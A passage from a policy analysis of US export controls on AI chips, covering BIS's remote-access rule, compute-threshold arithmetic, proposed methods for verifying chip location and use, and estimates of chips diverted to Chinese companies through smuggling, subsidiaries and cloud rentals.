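Chinese companies could also use American chips outside China, by buying them for foreign sites or renting them. BIS had required licences for such purchases since October 2023, but its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule gave the companies a way around this requirement, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. In 2026 the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce the requirement for Chinese companies wherever they were located. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

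In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export happens when hardware, software or technology reaches someone abroad. A customer that sends data to a distant computer and gets back the results receives neither the machine nor its software. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in another country without breaking US export rules.

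The November 2026 rule narrows that advice. Its new § 744.24 requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, an amount is significant when it exceeds 12 million TPP in total. Because the rule restricts the chips, which BIS already controls, BIS does not have to treat renting out computing power as an export.

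If a data centre imports chips for a German customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, the rule treats the change as a transfer within the country, for which the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. A rule that covered only new chips would do little, since a data centre could switch customers a month after importing them. BIS considers licence applications case by case.

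In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. A recent executive order substitutes the term "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". BIS also says in the rule that it wants to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. Section 744.24 is therefore the most relevant existing control for anyone designing a limit on training, although it applies to only one group of customers.

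Whether a sender needs a licence depends on what it knows when it ships or transfers the chips. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS expects both suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. But a supplier that investigates properly and is still deceived has not broken this requirement, even if the chips end up training a Chinese company's model.

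Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get the licence they need to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips. The threshold could still change, since BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore use 5,000 H100s in a foreign data centre to recommend products without triggering § 744.24, but the data centre would need a licence if the retailer used them to train a language model. The exemption works only if someone can tell the two uses apart, since both can run on the same chips.

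A separate licence requirement covers five countries that BIS added because of diversion risk, including Malaysia and Brazil. It applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are and has no 12-million-TPP threshold. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

### From TPP to training operations

To convert an amount of TPP into training operations, divide it by the bit length of the numbers, which gives the hardware's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. Then multiply by the share of that speed the chips achieve and by the number of seconds they run:

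Operations = (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds

At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP corresponds to a peak speed of 7.5×10^17 operations per second, or about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 3×10^17 operations per second, or 2.3×10^24 operations over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

A training run of 10^26 operations in the same 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s, or about 43 times as much hardware. A company with only 760 H100s would need more than ten years for that run, but it could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 months.

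The table applies the same calculation to the main quantities in the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Quantity in the rule | TPP | H100s | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: threshold for serving Chinese and certain other customers | 12 million | 760 | 2.3×10^24 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: yearly imports by one buyer without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2×10^24 |
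| AI Diffusion Rule: point at which sellers had to report an allied buyer's certificate | 253 million | 16,000 | 4.9×10^25 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 1.2×10^26 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: country allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5×10^26 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 9.8×10^26 |

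The AI Diffusion Rule's caps were quite permissive. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold in about two months. In 2027 an approved operator could have completed nearly 10^27 operations in 90 days, about as many as GPT-6 Astra took in 2026. By that measure, the caps would have come close to meeting BIS's goal of keeping these operators a year behind the frontier. The operators would have been further behind in hardware, since SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has nearly five times as much computing power as the 2027 ceiling.

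The ratio in the January 2026 rule could allow even more. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so on the same assumptions, 500,000 of them could perform about 1.5×10^27 operations in 90 days.

These conversions depend on numerical precision, since an H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 but has the same TPP at both. If a developer could train entirely at 8-bit precision with the same utilisation, 12 million TPP would yield 4.7×10^24 operations in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 would need only about 16,000 H100s. An agreement that used a hardware limit to enforce a limit on operations would have to state which precision it assumed, or set the hardware limit low enough to allow for the faster 8-bit rate.

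### Why linked data centres count together

If § 744.24 applied its threshold to each data centre separately, a Chinese company could evade it by renting 756 H100s at each of 43 sites. Each site would be just under the threshold of about 760 H100s, but together they would have the roughly 32,500 needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

The November 2026 rule therefore adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if a network allows them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A training run spread across data centres needs such links, because chips training the same model have to share their adjustments to it. The 43 sites would need to exchange data throughout the run. Otherwise, the company would end up with 43 separate models, each trained with about 2.3×10^24 operations.

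Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest. If an operator divided that capacity into pools of 700 H100s with no links between them, its customers could still run many smaller jobs but could not combine the pools for one large training run. The rule would then prevent the large run without BIS having to measure any training.

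The arrangement is harder to control when the sites belong to different companies. Suppose the 43 data centres had 43 owners, and the Chinese customer used its own software to connect the chips it rented. Each owner might know only about its own 756 H100s. Investigating who owns the customer would not reveal where else it rents. Even if the rule treated the connected sites as linked, an owner unaware of the connections would have little reason to think it needed a licence. A limit on a customer's total computing power would require suppliers to report their figures to someone who could add them up.

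### Training that needs no licence

None of these rules caps the computation in a training run. Under § 744.24, a data centre can provide a Chinese company with 700 H100s for as long as the company wants them. If BIS grants a licence for a larger amount, the threshold does not limit how long each training run lasts. BIS could add such a limit as a condition of the licence, but someone would then have to check that the company complied.

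The rules also don't restrict training by American companies in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to doing so, with a warning to cloud providers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS told American providers that when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights, they should watch for the risk that the subsidiary would send the model abroad.

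Some of the AI Diffusion Rule's provisions would even have encouraged training in the United States. American companies that wanted the rule's worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home, where the rule didn't limit its use. This was consistent with BIS's aim of keeping American companies ahead. BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, and designed the ceilings for approved operators elsewhere to keep them about a year behind. An international limit would have to apply to American companies too, and it would need a legal basis other than export control to cover their training at home.

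## Can a supply-chain rule show what a data centre is training?

An export licence shows that a named buyer expected to receive certain chips for a stated purpose. Enforcing a limit on training would also require knowing how many chips exist, where they are, who uses them, what they compute, and whether workloads in different places belong to the same training run. Officials can use serial numbers and site visits to check how many chips there are and where they are. It is harder to find out who uses them and what they compute, because most of the evidence is in companies' records and computer systems.

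BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and one existing approval requires data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Such conditions are only useful if someone can check what the data centres report. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Baker and colleagues considered what might eventually satisfy rival governments about how thousands of AI chips are used over several months. All three studies rely mainly on published research and expert judgement, because few of the methods have faced a serious attempt at evasion.

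### Counting the chips

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and built-in cryptographic identity at the factory. Every later owner would report where the chip was and whether they had resold or destroyed it. Ansari considers a registry achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

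BIS has only part of such a registry. Licence applications and export filings show what a company has received over the years, but not what it has now. Ownership also becomes harder to follow after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors, and many small resellers. An American seller is generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless the seller knew the reseller planned to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect a check of shipping documents to catch only unsophisticated violators.

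Inspections are more reliable. The data centre's operator first hands over its inventory and a map of its server racks. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the inventory. They also need to check that the machines work. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with Super Micro had staged non-working replicas of servers with serial-number stickers. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its secret key, which a replica could not do.

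BIS has too few staff to do this everywhere, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for the agency for 2027 would fully fix the shortage. They suggest using private auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors could also inspect by video, telling an employee with a camera which racks to show them. Unpredictable instructions would make it harder for the company to substitute an AI-generated feed.

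BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. If the owner had diverted 5% of its chips, 60 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the owner had 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips. Their argument is convincing for an owner of 100,000 chips, who would replace about 450 a year anyway. For an owner of 10,000, 60 requests would more than double the usual number of removals. The method also depends on the registry, since BIS cannot ask for a chip it does not know about.

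### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

The chip can be no farther from the landmark than light travels in half the round-trip time, which is about 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

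The true distance is usually much shorter than this maximum because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables seldom run straight, and the network and the chip both add delays. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum. A fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Near a border, even a short delay can make the test inconclusive. A landmark in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from China, would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out every site across the border.

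A chip's reply cannot travel faster than light, but its owner can exploit a loose time limit. Suppose BIS accepted replies to the Singapore landmark within 30 milliseconds, to allow for slow internet connections. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct private fibre line could reply in about 26 milliseconds and pass. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this kind of evasion and warn that an attacker could take over a landmark. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a site. They still rate the method's effectiveness as high, which seems generous because their definition of "medium" covers methods that a sophisticated actor can evade.

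Researchers have built a basic version of the location check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million, and landmarks another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, reports less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Either sum is small for a large chipmaker. The check works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

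### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 1% of the roughly 10 million Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

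The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. The original Senate text, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised House version by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The bill's sponsor proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The amendment would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location check by signal delay, an on-site audit, or a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The text does not direct Commerce to require off-switches or physical changes to chips, or to apply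 the checks to chips inside the United States.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members want those measures in the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

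The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking mechanisms could also give attackers a new way into the chips.

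Inspections under the bill may also be too predictable. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand, so Commerce would need to specify random or short-notice visits.

### Identifying the user

Cloud providers can verify their customers' identities much as banks have long had to. The provider collects the customer's legal name, registration number, owners, directors and intended use of the chips. It checks the names against the Entity List and other government lists, then searches company filings for hidden owners. It has to resolve any warning signs before supplying the customer, and record how it did so.

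BIS could require all of this now as a licence condition, and the November 2026 rule already calls for data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The main weakness is that a well-prepared front company could pass these checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, so that a small biology laboratory renting an unusually large cluster would attract attention. But a determined buyer could acquire a company that plausibly needed that many chips.

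### Working out what the chips compute

Cloud providers know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers use these billing records to calculate how many operations each customer runs, and report the totals twice a year. A provider that does not know its chips' utilisation could assume a standard value or estimate utilisation from power use.

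Billing records can set a firm upper limit on a customer's computation even without a utilisation figure. At 16-bit precision, an H100 running constantly at full speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A customer billed for fewer H100-hours cannot have completed a 16-bit run of that size with the provider. At 8-bit precision, the threshold is about 14 million hours. This check needs no access to the customer's code or data, but it relies on the provider keeping honest records. The billed hours also include any work other than training.

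A provider can look for patterns in power use, network traffic, memory use and processor activity that distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that software using such measurements identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose ten of 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, the rest were not training, and the software missed 5% of training runs and wrongly flagged 5% of other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs, but also about 50 other jobs. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

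Detecting training also does not show what kind of model a customer is training, and a data centre's operator would need to know that to apply the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems.

One method, proof of training, would check a developer's account of a run in several steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between one save and the next.
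2. It gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved version, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. The inspector picks some segments of the run at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats those segments and checks that they produce the next saved version.

This could confirm a declared run without repeating all of it, but researchers have not yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient at this scale.

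### Connecting separate workloads

If a developer rents from several providers, the providers have to combine their records to work out its total compute use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like those that banks use to share signs of fraud. A licence could require a provider to take part, but a provider that needed no licence could stay out. If the developer used ten front companies, the providers would also have to find out that the companies had the same owner.

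Network traffic gives another clue, because chips training one model have to exchange updates. Engineers have proposed chips that communicate slowly with any chip outside an approved group, which would make very large clusters inefficient. But training methods that need less communication are improving. According to Ansari, startups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents. These models are small by current standards, but they show that sites with slow connections between them can still train one model together.

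A developer can also divide a run over time. It could train a model to just below a computation threshold in one country, copy the weights to another, and continue there. Each data centre's records would show a permitted amount of computation. An inspector would need to know where the second site's starting weights came from and count the earlier training towards the total.

### Hardware that reports or limits use

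The chips themselves could measure training. An H100 already counts operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Governments could adapt these counters cheaply, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with the software that reads them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the rest of the system. It would monitor everything entering or leaving the chip and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

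Other designs could stop or slow a chip as well as measure its use. In one, thousands of small circuits would each have an allowance of computation and would shut down part of the chip when that allowance ran out. The owner would then need a new cryptographic licence to continue. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. In another proposal, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. BIS could favour such chips in its licensing decisions once they existed.

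Some AI chips also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, it could produce a signed statement, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. In April 2026 Ansari reported that existing versions did not support jobs spread across several AI chips, although Nvidia planned to add that support.

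The table compares the ratings. Those from Avellar and Grunewald give a method's maturity first and its effectiveness second.

| Method | What it could establish | Avellar and Grunewald | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Number and destination | Relatively established; low | Trade data analysis is currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Number and owner | Not rated separately | Near-term |
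| On-site inspection | Number and location | Established; high | Currently deployable |
| Random return requests | Location | Novel; high | Not rated |
| Signal delay | Location | Novel; high | Near-term |
| Customer checks | User | Established; medium | Near-term |
| Cloud usage records | Amount of computation | Novel; medium | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Type of computation | Not rated | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
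| Proof of training | Content of a declared run | Not rated | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | Amount of computation | Not rated | Requires R&D |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. If the world's computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, chips sold before metering was introduced would make up only about 3% of the total four years later. But those older chips would include all of today's, which are already enough for several frontier training runs.

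Baker and colleagues consider ways to avoid some of that wait. Inspectors could attach devices to existing data centres to intercept traffic between chips, or use sensors to compare power use with the declared work. Engineers would still have to build and test most of this equipment. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need less preparation. Baker and colleagues count each of these three as a separate layer of verification, along with the two kinds of device and the chips' own security features. How well the human methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A licence condition would do little to help a whistleblower whose own government was hiding the violation.

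### Chips that never needed a licence

BIS can attach licence conditions only to transactions that need a licence. This excludes ordinary sales to countries such as Germany, as well as data centres in the United States, which have received most of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Huawei's chips made in China never enter the American system, and the record for a smuggled chip may end with its last legal owner.

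Heat and electricity use can also help to find undeclared data centres. With servers and cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 32,500 needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts, which could show up in infrared images and electricity records. But many legitimate facilities use as much power, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. A developer could also spread the chips across smaller sites.

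Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on visits to particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspecting licensed data centres more often would likewise do little to reveal an unlicensed one.

### When the same model needs less computation

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations today, or about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days, and the requirement halves every year. After three years, developers could train an equally capable model with 1.25×10^25 operations, or about 4,100 H100s running for 90 days. After about five and a half years, 760 H100s, the November 2026 rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies, would be enough.

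If governments want to keep any developer from reaching a dangerous capability, they have to lower the compute threshold as training methods improve. The limit would then cover more developers and smaller clusters, which would be harder for inspectors to detect. If governments only want to slow the largest projects, a fixed threshold still forces developers to rely on better methods instead of more hardware. The most capable models would continue to improve, but probably more slowly.

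Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies several ways to avoid a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or add parameters after the initial training. It can also use more computation when the model answers questions, which a limit on training would not count. To cover these methods, an agreement would need rules on which earlier training counts towards a model's total, and perhaps a separate limit on computation during use.

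### Who receives the data

Most of these checks would send information to the US government. Auditors would upload their reports to a BIS database, owners would return chips to American embassies, and Nvidia's customers would use Fleet Intelligence for BIS audits. The US government keeps export filings confidential for commercial and security reasons, so India could not use them to check a data centre in Malaysia. The filings would also contain nothing about how an American company used chips at home. In both cases, other governments would have to rely on what the US government told them.

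Location checks would be the easiest to share. Each government could run its own landmarks, choose the random numbers and time the replies. It would still have to trust that Nvidia had put a unique key in every chip and kept no copy. Anyone with a copy could set up a computer near a landmark and impersonate a chip that was somewhere else.

Sharing information about what chips compute is harder because it could expose a developer's models or a government's military work. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides inspect before installation, and small computing clusters that both sides guard. The clusters would analyse the sensitive data and release only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit. This would reduce the need to trust an American chip designer. Governments would still have to agree on the devices and give each other access to them,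 including in American data centres.

Control over off-switches would be even more contentious. If the US government alone could renew a chip's licence, it could shut down another country's data centre during an unrelated dispute. Ansari describes proposals to require several governments to approve a large training run before it starts, but rates them as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designers would have to decide what happens when one government does not respond.

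## How much computing power has escaped the controls?

Chinese companies have obtained advanced AI computing power by four routes that US controls either forbid or failed to block. Middlemen have moved chips into China through other countries. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have bought chips for data centres abroad, and other Chinese customers have rented chips there remotely. Huawei also obtained chips that TSMC had made for a different customer. Nobody has a complete count for any of these routes.

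Only smuggling has a detailed estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power physically smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. The estimate starts from individual cases, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

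### Servers sent on to China

The largest prosecution concerns the server builder Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. Liaw and Sun were in custody and Chang was a fugitive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

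Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment explicitly traces about $510 million of them to China, shipped over three weeks in the spring of 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The indictment also alleges that the buyer sent most of the servers on and could not have stored or used so many itself. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that between half and all of them reached China. At the same price, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

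Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China or whether the other defendants are guilty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. It told investors that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls, according to CFO Dive.

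The best-supported figure in Epoch AI's list is much smaller, at 1,776 H100s. A plea deal in a case against a company called Hao Global covers these chips, which investigators believe reached China. Another case is larger but unproven. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026). Epoch AI's list predates that arrest.

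Singapore has brought its own case over servers bought there. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 chips to the Aperia group of companies and 5,600 to another buyer, Li Ming. In July 2026, prosecutors charged four companies and added charges against Li and three Aperia officers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). The charges include fraud and money laundering under Singaporean law, so a conviction would not necessarily establish that the chips reached China. Aperia denies the allegations, and its former chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*.

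Customs data provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price implied by the Super Micro figures, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, some of those servers may have held no controlled chips, and countries often record the same trade differently. The gap may also include servers from the cases above, so adding it to them could count some servers twice.

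### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 to rent out AI chips, is the second-largest case on Epoch AI's list. It became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as missing. The gap does not show where the chips went, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

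The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The statement, issued in November 2026, announced no charges and gave no figure for missing chips.

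Singapore's police have investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. A year later they found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed any offence, but warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. It denies wrongdoing and was not on the Entity List in mid-November, according to 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026).

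Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so that month's imports could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten weeks. The records do not show the chips leaving Malaysia.

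Nvidia's statements are also hard to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that the US government had said Nvidia did not need to cut Megaspeed off, and that its inventory checks had found everything in place. Bloomberg later found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. If those were the same 50,000 chips missing from the site inventories, Nvidia may have checked the sites against a list that left them out. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

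In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that work as a single unit, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) says that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, traced a 72-chip system found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. These reports are good evidence that one rack reached China, but they cannot account for tens of thousands of chips.

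### Purchases by subsidiaries abroad

Chinese companies could also train on chips that never entered China, by having a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia buy them. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence for such sales.

The route reopened, at least in practice, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement from one section of BIS's regulations to another, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters could read the announcement as suspending the older requirement too. BIS's one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, says the non-enforcement policy never covered the subsidiary requirement, because that requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule.

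Officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Some members of the administration privately believed its own decisions had left one open, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On BIS's reading, any company that sold to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law. A seller charged with this would presumably cite the May 2025 announcement in its defence.

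Almost nothing is known about how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) reports that one unnamed source told the South China Morning Post the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. It also cites a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Neither figure is good evidence of how many the subsidiaries bought, since American and Malaysian companies were building data centres there too. But these purchases could plausibly rival smuggling in scale. Even 100,000 B200s, Blackwell chips about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, would be enough for seven runs of 10^26 operations at once. Unlike smuggled chips, they could be used openly in one large data centre with full support from the manufacturer.

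### Rented chips

Renting computing power generally needed no licence before the November 2026 rule, so prosecutors usually have nothing to charge. It got around the purpose of the controls without violating them.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The rental came to light because the provider, a British company called Nscale, wanted to list its shares in the United States. The subsidiary supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings did not directly mention ByteDance. The chips amount to about 4,500 H100-equivalents, which is six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule but only about a seventh of what a 10^26 training run needs to finish in 90 days.

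In another arrangement, a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). A supplier that checked only its direct customer could easily miss who was using the chips.

No reliable total exists for how much computing power Chinese customers rent from the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are commercially available to rent. If Chinese customers rented 5% of those, they would have 450,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody has published the records that would show whether 5% is too high or too low.

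### Silicon made for another customer

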